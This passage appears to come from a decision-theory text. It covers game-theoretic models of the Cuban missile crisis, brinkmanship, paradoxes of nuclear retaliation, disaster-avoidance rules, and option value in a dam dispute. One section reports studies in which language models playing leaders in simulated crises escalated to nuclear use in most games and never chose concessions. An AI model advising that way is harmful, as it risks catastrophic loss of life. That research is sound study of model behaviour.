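Stefánsson weakens the trade-off assumption. He sets a threshold below which outcomes are catastrophic, and assumes that a higher chance of the better prize can make up for a drop in the worse one only if the new, lower outcome is still above the threshold. If O₁ is the only catastrophe, the proof stops at [O₅, 2/3, O₂]. Restricting continuity between neighbours in the same way would not be enough, because the proof uses that assumption only once, at the top of the list. A drawback of the weaker trade-off assumption is that the agent treats the risk of the last acceptable outcome quite differently from the risk of the first catastrophic one, even though the two may be only a dollar or a minute apart.

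He then looks for a form of continuity that an opponent of the full axiom could accept even for catastrophes. Under his "distance continuity", the agent accepts some risk of a catastrophe if and only if the prize is far enough above what the agent already has. In his example there are ten outcomes, only O₁ is catastrophic, and the prize must be at least seven places higher, so an agent at O₃ would accept some risk of O₁ for a chance of O₁₀, but an agent at O₄ would accept none. This resembles the comments of the researchers who found the prize too small, or who would have swallowed the pill if they were very poor.

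Stefánsson concedes that counting places is a crude measure of distance when some steps matter more than others. He also expects some opponents of continuity to reject even this condition, because they would never risk a catastrophe from a good enough starting point, however large the prize. He finds that position too extreme. His compromise still leaves an analyst with no consistent finite utility to assign to O₁, because some lottery between O₁₀ and O₁ is exactly as good as O₃, but none is exactly as good as O₉.

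## The Cuban missile crisis as a game of Chicken

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach much of American territory. President Kennedy's advisers considered an air strike to destroy the missiles, perhaps followed by an invasion, and a naval blockade to stop more from arriving. Kennedy chose the blockade and kept the air strike in reserve. After thirteen days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

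Game theorists often model the crisis as Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The political scientist Steven Brams (2001), in *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis*, sets it out with two options for each side and ranks from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), the American rank first:

| | Soviet Union withdraws the missiles | Soviet Union keeps the missiles |
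|---|---|---|
| US blockades | 3, 3 (compromise) | 2, 4 (Soviet victory) |
| US launches air strike | 4, 2 (US victory) | 1, 1 (nuclear war) |

The ranks are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the bottom two swapped, so neither side has a dominant strategy.

### What the ranks settle

If the Soviets keep their missiles, the United States does better with the blockade (2) than with the air strike (1). If they withdraw them, it does better with the air strike (4) than with the blockade (3). The Soviets face the same incentives, so the game has two Nash equilibria, in each of which one side stands firm and the other yields. War is not an equilibrium because either side would gain by yielding, and compromise is not one because either side would gain by standing firm while the other yielded.

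We can't predict from the ranks which side will yield, because the game is the same for both sides. We also can't use them to predict how much risk each side will run to find out, because nuclear war has rank 1 whether it is slightly worse than losing face or the end of both countries.

### Putting a number on war

Suppose both sides get 0 if both yield, the winner gets 1 and the loser −1 if only one yields, and each gets −D if there is war, with D greater than 1. Let q be the chance that the Soviet side stands firm. For the United States,

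standing firm is worth (1 − q) · 1 + q · (−D)

yielding is worth (1 − q) · 0 + q · (−1) = −q

The two are equal when 1 − q − qD = −q, which gives q = 1/D. The United States is willing to leave its own choice to chance only at that value, and the same holds for the Soviet Union. So there is a third equilibrium besides the two above, in which each side stands firm with probability 1/D and war has probability 1/D².

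With D at 10, each side stands firm 10% of the time and the chance of war is 1%. With D at 1,000, each stands firm one time in a thousand and the chance of war is one in a million. Making war a hundred times worse makes it ten thousand times less likely, so the expected loss from war (D × 1/D²) falls from 0.1 to 0.001. This arithmetic underlies the hope that terrible weapons keep the peace, but the result depends on both governments knowing how bad war would be. If both act as though D were 10 when it is really 1,000, the chance of war stays at 1% and the expected loss from it is 10.

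In the equilibrium, each side's chance of standing firm depends on the other side's payoffs, because it has to leave the other side indifferent between standing firm and backing down. If war means a loss of 10 for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union, the Soviets stand firm one time in ten and the Americans one time in a thousand. It is hard to believe that the government with far more to lose from war would stand firm more often.

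If D is infinite, this equilibrium disappears. If there is any chance that the other side will stand firm, standing firm has an expected utility of minus infinity, so yielding is the only sensible choice. But if both sides are certain to yield, either could stand firm and collect the 1 without risk. The only equilibria left are the two in which one side stands firm and the other yields. And if every option carries some risk of war, an infinite D makes them all equally bad, as an infinitely bad death did in the pill example.

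### Critical risk

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, approached the problem from the point of view of one side that doesn't know what the other will do. His "critical risk" is the highest chance of the other side's firmness at which one still stands firm oneself. In the game above it is 1/D. If losing costs L instead of 1, the same comparison gives

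critical risk = 1 / (1 + D − L)

With D at 1,000 and L at 1, a government should yield as soon as it thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that its opponent won't. If L is 999, because defeat would be nearly as bad as war, it should hold out until that chance reaches one half. This critical risk depends on the gap between losing and war, so a threat works best when it comes with an easy way to give in. Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba made withdrawal less damaging for Khrushchev and so lowered his critical risk.

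The threatener must then convince the other side that the danger exceeds its critical risk. Ellsberg (1968) explains in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that this is difficult because carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too, and the victim knows it. He lists four remedies. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, like a driver who rips off the steering wheel in full view of the other. It can also stake something that it will lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational. Ellsberg adds that Hitler actually was irrational.

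### A threat that leaves something to chance

A government that threatens to start a nuclear war over missiles in Cuba is threatening to inflict −D on itself. Its opponent therefore has reason to doubt the threat, whether or not the government could ever have good reason to carry it out. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) proposed a way around this difficulty in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A government can threaten to do something, such as stopping ships at sea or putting bombers on alert, that might lead to a war nobody decided to start. This threat is easier to believe because a leader who would never choose nuclear war may well accept some chance of it.

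In *We Haven't Got But One More Day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019) define brinkmanship as creating a risk that is high enough to deter the adversary and low enough to be acceptable to the side that creates it. Suppose D is 1,000 for both sides, and the United States thinks there is one chance in ten that the Soviet leaders are hard-liners who will keep the missiles whatever happens. The United States threatens a course of action with a 1% risk of war.

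- Soviet leaders who are not hard-liners compare −1 for withdrawing with 0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · (−1,000) = −9.01 for staying, and withdraw.
- The United States wins 1 nine times out of ten. Otherwise it gets 0.99 · (−1) + 0.01 · (−1,000) = −10.99. On average that is about −0.2, which is better than the −1 it gets by leaving the missiles alone.

On the same assumptions, a threat of certain war would give the United States a payoff of −99.1. A threat with a 0.1% risk of war would expose it to little danger, but the Soviets would rather run that risk than withdraw. The usable range of risk is about 0.2% to 1.8%. It shrinks as hard-liners become more likely, and if the United States puts the chance of them at 60%, no risk is both high enough to frighten the Soviets and low enough for the United States to tolerate.

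A 2026 essay in *War Room*, the US Army War College's online journal, recommends the idea for deterring China. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* objects that such a threat really does leave the catastrophe to chance. In the example, the overall chance of war is only one in a thousand, but a government that uses the same method in twenty crises runs a risk of about 2%.

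### What the leaders feared

Brams himself thinks that Chicken fits the crisis badly. The Soviets chose their response after seeing the blockade, and the United States never treated the blockade as its final move. He also thinks the American ranks are wrong. In his preferred version, Washington's best outcome is an air strike on missiles that the Soviets insist on keeping, followed by compromise. An air strike on missiles already on their way out comes third, since Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, feared it would look like "a Pearl Harbor in reverse." Giving in comes last. This game has no equilibrium unless the players randomize, because in every cell one side would do better by changing its choice. Brams reaches compromise by letting the players think several moves and countermoves ahead.

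The new matrix does not include nuclear war. The same pair of actions, an American air strike while the Soviet Union stands firm, is the worst outcome for both sides in one version and the best for the United States in the other. The ranking depends on what one thinks would have happened after the strike. Part of Brams's evidence is Robert Kennedy's statement that if the Soviets did not remove the bases, "we would remove them." But a government that ranked war last would have said the same thing, because making such threats is how one plays Chicken. In *A Game-Theoretic History of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Zagare finds Schelling's explanation at odds with the consensus among historians, and Brams's at odds with the full course of events.

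The records suggest that both leaders feared losing control. On 26 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that they were pulling on a rope with the knot of war tied in it, and that the knot might become too tight for anyone to undo. The next day Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval. This is closer to Schelling's idea than to a choice between two rows of a matrix, except that Schelling's threatener sets the risk, while Kennedy and Khrushchev were struggling to contain it. Dixit and colleagues complain that game theorists rarely model the crisis with actual numbers. Their own model is a game of Chicken that unfolds over time, with parameters from historical accounts. In it, the probability of nuclear war rises as high as 60% during the thirteen days, and they conclude that both sides lost control of the risk. McDermott and her co-authors point to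 another source of chance, the leaders' emotions, which a cost-benefit model of deterrence leaves out.

According to Brams, Kennedy put the odds of war at between 1/3 and 1/2. If he thought that was the risk of standing firm, and stood firm anyway, his critical risk was at least 1/3. The formula then implies that D − L was at most 2, meaning that nuclear war was worse than losing by no more than twice the difference between compromise and victory. Kennedy is unlikely to have seen it that way. He may have thought that backing down over Cuba would only lead to war somewhere else, in which case L was nearly as large as D. He may also have thought he could still back down later, so the odds didn't describe the risk of any single choice. Or the odds may have expressed his fear without guiding his decisions.

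### The case against the number

The best-documented nuclear crisis gives such a poor estimate of D that D may not have a definite value. To measure it by matching lotteries, a government would have to state what chance of nuclear war it finds exactly as bad as leaving the missiles in Cuba. No government has stated such a probability, and its members would probably disagree about it. There has also been no nuclear war between nuclear-armed rivals from which to estimate how bad or how likely one would be.

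The mathematical biologist and game theorist Anatol Rapoport pressed this objection in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). He thought strategists were inventing utilities and probabilities for an event without precedent and then treating the results as science. He also noted that they often conceded nobody could win a nuclear war, even in works meant to show how to win one. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that the appeal of the strategists' thinking was that it seemed to bring international conflict near "the serene infallibility of equations." Zagare (2017), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, counts Morgenstern, a co-founder of game theory, among those who also objected when strategists took it up.

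Philip Green, a political theorist, was more concerned with what the numbers conceal. His book *Deadly Logic* (1966) attacks the theory of deterrence, and an earlier essay in *Dissent* makes a similar case. The essay, *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that strategists such as Schelling, Ellsberg, Morgenstern and Herman Kahn borrow the authority of an academic discipline, so that a casual reader will think opponents of deterrence are biased or ignorant. Someone who writes −1,000 in a cell has decided to accept a risk of nuclear war just under one in a thousand for a chance of victory. The matrix also contains payoffs for only two governments. Deaths in Cuba, or in countries with no part in the quarrel, count only as much as Washington or Moscow cares about them, and readers can't tell from the number how much that is.

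Kahn answered critics of his cold reasoning by asking whether they would prefer a warm, human error. Ellsberg conceded much of the first objection, writing that successful blackmail is "an art" and lies outside logic because payoffs and risks are subjective. A defender can add that a president who orders a blockade has judged some risk of war acceptable, even if nobody writes down a number. Some results also don't depend on the exact value of D. For every finite D above 1, the game has two equilibria in which one side yields, and a side's critical risk falls as war gets worse.

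These replies justify using the model to think with, but not to settle policy. Whether removing the missiles was worth a 1% risk of war depends on the value of D, which the general results don't help determine. Green's complaint about authority also still holds, because a president who accepts a risk answers for it to the public, while an analyst who puts it into a payoff can pass it off as a technical assumption.

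### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to simulate a nuclear crisis with language models. Three models released in 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns altogether. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from a scale of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. The rules also included the risk of unintended escalation that Schelling's threat relies on. Once a side reached the nuclear part of the scale, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would push its action one to three steps higher, and only that side would know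 it was an accident.

In 95% of the games at least one side reached or passed the rung for tactical nuclear use, and in 76% there were threats against cities or worse. The 95% figure may overstate how often anyone fired a nuclear weapon, because two of the higher rungs are themselves threats. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lower rung but an accident escalated the move to all-out war. No model picked any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

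GPT-5.2 changed most between settings. In open-ended games it crossed the tactical threshold 17% of the time and lost every game against the other two models. In games with a deadline it crossed the threshold every time and won 75%. Payne attributes this mainly to the deadline but admits he can't fully separate it from the content of the scenarios. In one deadline scenario, players were told that defeat meant the end of their nation's independence, and in another that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Instructions like these bring L close to D, so an expected-utility maximizer would take more risks too.

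The scoring matters at least as much. The side with the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Mutual destruction required both sides to choose all-out war in the same turn, so a player who cared only about winning was not in a game of Chicken. Payne assumed that the models would value the security of their state, but he did not write this into the code, so each model had to supply its own value for D. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, adds that accidents could only make things worse. The totals for each model's behaviour include the 46 accidental escalations.

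However, payoffs don't fully determine what the models do. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a board game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them is always the winning move. Although the payoffs stayed the same, some models recommended a launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Models are much more restrained when they have no score to maximize. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, though nuclear threats made up between 8% and 22% of answers, depending on the model. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear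 strike raised the share of nuclear answers by at most 8 percentage points. The country the model was advising made more difference, as the share was 31% for North Korea and about 10% for the United States.

Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An analyst who used these choices to fill in a payoff matrix would rank the same outcomes differently depending on the run.

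## Nuclear retaliation: a threat no one would prefer to carry out

Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance never requires a government to start a nuclear war deliberately. The nuclear powers also rely on the simpler threat of answering a nuclear attack with one of their own. Once the attack has happened, retaliation cannot prevent it and may only add to the deaths. An agent who always chooses the outcome with the higher utility would then hold back, even if they had excellent reasons beforehand for threatening to retaliate.

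Suppose a country gives peace a utility of 0, a nuclear attack on it −100, and an attack followed by its own retaliation −120, since retaliating would kill millions of people for nothing and invite more strikes. With no threat, the chance of an attack is 10%. If the rival believes that the country will retaliate, the chance falls to 1%. Suppose also that the rival has good spies, so it believes the threat only if the country really intends to carry it out. The expected utilities are

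intending to retaliate: 0.99 · 0 + 0.01 · (−120) = −1.2

not intending to retaliate: 0.90 · 0 + 0.10 · (−100) = −10

The intention to retaliate is worth having. But if the attack comes anyway, the country prefers not to retaliate, because its utility is then −100 rather than −120.

If the rival believed the bluff, its expected utility would be −1, slightly better than that of a real intention to retaliate. But if the rival sees through it, the chance of an attack goes back up to 10%. Bluffing is therefore the better choice only if the chance of exposure is below about 2.2%.

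### Working back from the last move

Game theorists usually use backward induction to analyze games in which players take turns. They start with the last decision, work out what the player making it would choose, and treat that choice as known when analyzing the decision before it. Suppose the rival gets 0 from peace, 10 from an unanswered attack and −1,000 from an attack that brings retaliation.

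1. The last decision is whether to retaliate. The country compares −120 with −100 and does nothing.
2. The rival can do the same sum. It expects 10 from attacking and 0 from peace, so it attacks.
3. The country's threat came before both decisions and changed none of the payoffs, so it has no effect.

If there is a 10% chance that the rival has these payoffs, the chance of an attack stays at 10% whatever the country announces.

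If a country plans to retaliate and its rival keeps the peace, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The rival would lose by attacking, and the country gains nothing by dropping a plan it never has to carry out. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame perfection, under which each player's strategy must also be best in parts of the game that are never reached. The plan to retaliate fails this standard because, once attacked, the country would prefer not to carry it out.

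The argument assumes that the rival is certain the country will act on its ranking. With these payoffs, the rival keeps the peace if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 10/1,010, or about 1%. Retaliation would harm the rival so much that even a small doubt about the country's restraint can deter it.

### An intention that is better to have than to act on

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) asks whether it can be right to intend something that would be wrong to do. He defines a "special deterrent situation" by four conditions. First, the agent can probably prevent a terrible and unjust offence only by really intending to harm innocent people in return. Second, the intention would very likely work. Third, both harms are very large, and the retaliation would do about as much harm as the offence or less. Fourth, if the offence happened anyway, the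 agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka's example is a superpower that expects spies to discover any bluff. He thinks real cases are rare because bluffing is usually a promising option.

In such a situation, Kavka argues, it is right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to carry it out. This contradicts a principle he finds in Aquinas, Kant and many others, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Intentions usually matter only because of the acts they lead to. But a deterrent intention also affects what the other side does, and if it works, the intended act never takes place. In his 1987 book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka argues that it is also rational to form the intention, because −1.2 is better than −10, and irrational to carry it out, because −120 is worse than −100.

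Nuclear retaliation can be immoral without being irrational. A government that wants revenge and cares nothing for foreign lives may have no reason of its own to hold back after an all-out attack.

Kavka accepts that a fully rational agent cannot form the intention to retaliate, because it knows it would have conclusive reasons not to do so. To deter the rival, it would have to make itself less rational or less good, perhaps through re-education that left it caring more about retribution than about innocent people. Strategists had already discussed handing control of the weapons to a vengeful person or an automatic device, and Kavka adds that an agent can make its own future self vengeful.

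The philosopher David Lewis sides with Kavka, but in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) he raises a serious difficulty with this solution. An intention seems to include a desire that moves the agent to act. If the country gives itself a desire to retaliate, retaliating satisfies one of its desires, and it is no longer clear why retaliating is irrational. Lewis replies that the new desire doesn't fit with the country's other desires, so acting on it doesn't serve its desires as a whole.

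His reply works only if the new desire remains isolated. Suppose the re-education changes the whole ranking, so that an attack followed by retaliation now has a utility of −90. The country then retaliates because it prefers to, and it still chooses the outcome with the higher utility. But its utility function no longer stays the same throughout the game, as was assumed. Judged by the old function, acquiring the new one was the best available move.

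Others object on moral grounds. In *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin compares two imaginary machines that can each deflect half of all incoming missiles. One sends them to enemy cities, and the other can only send them back to their launch sites. Dworkin accepts the second machine even if the launch sites are near cities and just as many civilians would die, because its owner does not use the danger to civilians as a deterrent. Kavka answers that refusing the first machine may show better character, but using it can still be permissible if the risk is small and the benefit large. If Dworkin is right, a utility function that counts only deaths leaves out what is wrong with the threat, since the deaths are the same in both cases.

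### Carrying out a rational policy

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), the philosopher David Gauthier agrees that intending to retaliate is rational but concludes that retaliating is rational too. As MacIntosh summarizes the argument in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), forming the intention is rational because it maximizes expected utility, and if an intention is rational, so is the act intended. The country should therefore adopt the policy worth −1.2 and, if deterrence fails, retaliate and accept a utility of −120. Gauthier holds that a rational agent sometimes knowingly takes the outcome it ranks lower, though he does not claim that retaliating would do any good once deterrence has failed.

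Gauthier argues that agents who can retaliate do better on average than agents who can't. Kavka replies that success doesn't prove rationality. If an eccentric billionaire gave fortunes to everyone with some irrational trait, it would make sense to acquire the trait, but the trait would still be irrational. Gauthier also argues that rational agents assess whole plans instead of single steps. Kavka grants that sticking to plans has advantages, such as saving effort and making cooperation easier. But people normally reconsider a plan when the stakes are high and they learn something important, and a country that has just suffered a nuclear attack has learned that its plan to prevent one has failed.

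Kavka's main objection is the toxin puzzle. Someone offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you very ill for a day. They pay you in the morning, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. You have a strong reason to form the intention, but by the afternoon you have no reason to drink. If Gauthier is right, you should drink anyway. Someone could accept that conclusion when the result is a day's illness, but it is much harder to accept when the act is a nuclear strike that does no good.

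Brams and Kilgour, a political scientist and a mathematician, objected in 1985 that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if a prior commitment guarantees that the threat will be carried out. An automatic device would provide that guarantee and preserve the −1.2. But then nobody would make a decision after the attack, so the question of whether retaliating is rational wouldn't arise.

Gauthier later gave up his defence of retaliation, but he still held that it can be rational to take the lower-ranked outcome. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he compares carrying out a plan with never having adopted it. Suppose a farmer promises to help with a neighbour's harvest next week in return for help this week. Keeping the promise takes a day's work, but the farmer still ends up better off than with no agreement. A country that carries out a threat that failed to deter ends up at −120, while without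 the threat it would have had −100 at worst. MacIntosh therefore describes the 1994 theory as covering assurances but not threats of retaliation. By the same test, you should still drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

### Two acts and one commander

In a 1984 paper, Gauthier accuses people like Kavka of inconsistency because they accept a deterrent policy but reject the actions it requires. Lewis sees no inconsistency, because forming an intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are different acts, and one can be right while the other is wrong, even if the first might cause the second.

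Lewis then asks what to think of the crews in the missile fields. If American deterrence fits the paradox, they have protected their country in the best way possible, and they are also ready to massacre people who have no say in what their government does. Lewis judges them to be a mixture of good and evil and sees no need for an overall verdict, which he leaves to those who believe in a last judgment.

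Judging the intention to retaliate separately from the act is consistent, but hard to use as advice. A government that accepts both verdicts will form the intention while expecting to hold back if deterrence fails. A rival that knows this can conclude by backward induction that the government won't retaliate, so the threat no longer deters it. Lewis can say that the government should make itself unable to hold back, but this brings back the problem of how a rational agent gives itself the intention to retaliate.

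Lewis thinks the paradox has nothing to do with actual nuclear deterrence, because no commander could know that retaliation was useless. After a large attack, a president would have only a rough idea of what had exploded where, how many people would survive, and what weapons the enemy had left. A counterattack might destroy those weapons or stop the war, or it might provoke another strike. If retaliation has a utility of −120 when it achieves nothing and −40 when it ends the war before all is lost, the president prefers to retaliate if the chance of ending the war is above one in four. The threat is then consistent with backward induction, because the country would want to carry it out.

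Lewis therefore concludes that an intention to retaliate only when it would be right is enough, and that it provides "deterrence galore." Kavka and the philosopher Anthony Kenny had suggested that a darker threat lies behind this intention, to answer an all-out attack on cities in kind. Kenny thinks it wrong even to intend such retaliation. Lewis replies that leaders could not recognize an all-out attack when it came, and that if they did intend useless revenge, the intention would be wrong because deterrence doesn't need it.

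This depends on deterrence being easy. Lewis points to its long record of success, but the absence of a superpower war is weak evidence. Fogarty notes that before 1914 people could likewise have credited alliances and the balance of power with keeping the peace. Kavka agrees that merely possessing nuclear weapons probably deters cautious leaders, but he wants a policy that would also deter a reckless one and never fail. Changing the policy after such a leader appears might take too long, just as the Western democracies were slow to recognize the threat from Hitler.

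### Players who prefer to retaliate

In *Perfect Deterrence* (2000), Zagare and Kilgour drop the assumption that retaliation is always the worse option. In their theory, a threat is credible only if the player would prefer to carry it out when the time came. The other side often doesn't know whether it faces such a player, so credibility becomes a matter of probability. A country that assigns retaliation a utility of −120 has no credible threat, but it may benefit if its rival suspects that the true figure is −90. With the payoffs above, a probability of just over 1% is enough to deter the rival. The paradox disappears because agents in this theory always choose the outcome with the higher utility.

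It is hard to show that anyone has the required preference. A theorist who assigns −90 because deterrence has worked can't use the number to explain why it worked, and no government has ever faced the choice that would reveal its ranking. Some philosophers doubt that such a preference could be rational. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (1996) considers the possibility that a truly rational agent can't aim at senseless, destructive revenge. The axioms of expected utility don't rule out this aim, so an agent who consistently prefers revenge satisfies them.

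### Making disaster least likely

All of these arguments use an example with exact utilities and probabilities, which no government has for a real nuclear war. In 1980 Kavka proposed a rule that doesn't need such numbers for choosing between nuclear deterrence and unilateral disarmament. In his view, deterrence risked nuclear war, while disarmament risked domination by the rival superpower, which was a lesser disaster but a more likely one.

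Kavka called his rule the Disaster Avoidance Principle. It applies to choices "between potential disasters under two-dimensional uncertainty," where the chooser has no reliable figures for the utilities or the probabilities but is confident of their order (quoted in McMahan 1986, *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*). Under the rule, it is then rational to choose the option that makes disaster least likely. Kavka concluded that deterrence was permissible from a utilitarian point of view, on the assumption that nuclear war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination after disarmament.

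McMahan, a philosopher who favours disarmament over the deterrence policy of the time, objects that this assumption is not enough. Each policy carries some risk of both disasters, so one must compare the totals. Here are two sets of invented probabilities, treating the disasters as mutually exclusive:

| | Nuclear war | Domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: arming | 2% | 1% | 3% |
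| Case 1: disarming | 0.5% | 10% | 10.5% |
| Case 2: arming | 9% | 4% | 13% |
| Case 2: disarming | 1% | 10% | 11% |

The four risks come in the same order in both cases. From least to most likely, they are war after disarming, domination under arming, war under arming and domination after disarming. But arming makes disaster less likely overall in the first case, and disarming does in the second. Someone who knows only the order therefore can't tell which policy the principle recommends.

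The problem would not arise if war were at least as likely after disarmament as domination is under deterrence, but McMahan doubts that it would be. American disarmament would remove the Soviet Union's main reason for a pre-emptive strike and the risk of an accidental American launch starting a war. Supporters of deterrence had themselves warned that small weaknesses in the American arsenal might let the Soviets force a surrender.

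An expected-utility maximizer also needs to know how bad each disaster is. If peace has a utility of 0, domination −1 and nuclear war −W, the first case gives

arming: −0.02 · W − 0.01

disarming: −0.005 · W − 0.10

Disarming is better if W is above 6. The Disaster Avoidance Principle recommends arming in this case whether war is twice or a thousand times as bad as domination. McMahan thinks the difference is enormous, because nuclear war might cause human extinction. He thinks it matters far more that future generations exist than that they live free of Soviet rule. He accepts that most scientists thought extinction unlikely.

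In *Immoral Risks* (1985), the philosopher Douglas Lackey calculated that, on utilitarian grounds, deterrence is justified only if it makes a two-sided nuclear war more than fifteen times less likely than a one-sided attack would be after disarmament. He did not believe that it did. If those were the only two possible disasters and war under deterrence were five times less likely than an attack after disarmament, deterrence would be the right choice under Kavka's rule but unjustified by Lackey's calculation.

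Maximin, which chooses the option with the best worst case, requires no probabilities. If nuclear war is possible under both deterrence and disarmament, maximin favours neither. If disarmament made nuclear war impossible, maximin would recommend it even if it made domination certain and the risk of war under deterrence was only one in a billion. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* warns more generally that eliminating the worst case can impose high risks and costs. Kavka's rule avoids this extreme because it takes the chance of the lesser disaster into account.

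McMahan instead proposes accepting a higher risk of the lesser disaster in exchange for a lower risk of the greater one, provided that the increase is not significantly larger than the decrease and there are no other serious drawbacks. Disarming passes this test in the second case, where it cuts the risk of war by 8 percentage points and raises the risk of domination by 6. It fails in the first case, where it cuts the risk of war by only 1.5 points and raises the risk of domination by 9. But the test requires some idea of the size of these changes, which is more information than the ordering Kavka relied on. McMahan's criticism shows that Kavka's rule needs similar information unless the order of the risks is enough to determine which total is smaller.

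A broader objection applies to rules that put avoiding disaster ahead of everything else. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves that two plausible versions of such a rule are difficult to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Kavka restricts his principle to choices where reliable numbers are missing, but this does not in itself avoid the objection. Defenders of precaution have made a similar reply to Peterson's impossibility proofs, and *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's results to cases where probabilities are deeply uncertain or values can't be compared.

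## Damming a canyon: the value of not doing what cannot be undone

Nuclear war would be both extremely bad and permanent, so it is hard to tell how much of the case for caution comes from each. A dispute over a dam makes it easier to see what permanence adds, because flooding a canyon would have been irreversible but far less harmful than a war.

Hells Canyon, on the Snake River between Idaho and Oregon, is the deepest gorge in North America. By 1967 the Idaho Power Company had built three dams there, and several parties wanted to build a fourth downstream. According to Time's *Power One Worth Waiting For*, a consortium of private power firms planned a 670-foot-high dam costing $257 million. A group of public utilities and the Department of the Interior had rival plans. The Federal Power Commission chose the consortium, but in 1967 the Supreme Court sent the case back and told the commission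 to consider whether building no dam at all would serve the public better.

The economist John Krutilla testified when the commission reopened the case. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf, 2016) recounts that in a 1958 book Krutilla had compared plans for damming the canyon and treated its scenery as outside economics. By 1967 he had changed his mind, arguing that if people want a landscape to stay as it is, destroying it is a cost like any other. He also pointed out that a preserved canyon can still be dammed later, but damming it is irreversible.

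### What the canyon had to be worth

Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, couldn't measure everything the canyon was worth, so they asked how much it would have to be worth in the first year for preservation to match the dam. The usual method put the dam's benefits at $2.9 million a year, but it assumed that other sources of power would never get cheaper. Allowing for technical progress cut the dam's net value by about half, and at a discount rate of 9% its present value was $13.8 million.

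The value of the wild canyon, by contrast, would grow as more people, with more money, looked for unspoiled places to visit. In the main case, it grew at first by about 15% a year. The wild canyon then had to be worth only $80,122 in the first year to match the dam, and fishing and hunting alone were worth about $895,000.

That conclusion depends heavily on the growth. Without it, $895,000 a year for ever has a present value of only about $9.9 million at 9%, which is less than the value of the dam. Steady growth of about 2.5% a year would make the two equal. So the case for preserving the canyon depended on a forecast of tastes and incomes decades ahead.

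In their model, irreversibility means that the developed area can never shrink. It can then be right to refuse a dam that would pay today if people would soon wish it gone. Since they expected the dam's value to fall and the canyon's to rise, they concluded that the dam should be built "immediately, if at all." They noted that a later government could reverse a decision not to build if, for example, energy costs stopped falling, but they assigned no value to keeping that option.

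### The value of finding out

Two papers of 1974 supplied that value, one by the French economist Claude Henry and the other by Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Suppose a dam is worth 100 if we build it now and 90 if we build it next year. Preserving the canyon will prove to be worth either 160 or 20, with equal chances, and next year we will find out which. The average is 90, so an analyst who replaces the uncertain value with its average will recommend building now, by 100 to 90. But if we wait, we can keep the canyon if it is worth 160 and build the dam if it isn't:

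waiting and then choosing: 1/2 · 160 + 1/2 · 90 = 125

If we waited and learned nothing, we would choose next year between a dam worth 90 and a canyon worth 90 on average, so waiting would be worth 90. The chance to learn is therefore worth 35. Economists call this the quasi-option value.

The average undervalues waiting because it includes the case in which we keep a canyon worth only 20, when we would build the dam instead if we knew that. If V is the canyon's value and b is the value of next year's dam, waiting is worth the average of max(V, b), but the analyst has used max(average of V, b). The first is never smaller than the second, and it is larger whenever learning V could change the decision. Learning V can't improve the option of building now, because we can't undo the flooding.

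*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes quasi-option value from the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use in investment theory. Dixit and Pindyck's option value subtracts what is lost by waiting, which is 10 of the dam's value in this example, leaving 25. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the corresponding rule for businesses, that they should commit only when deferring costs more than the expected information is worth.

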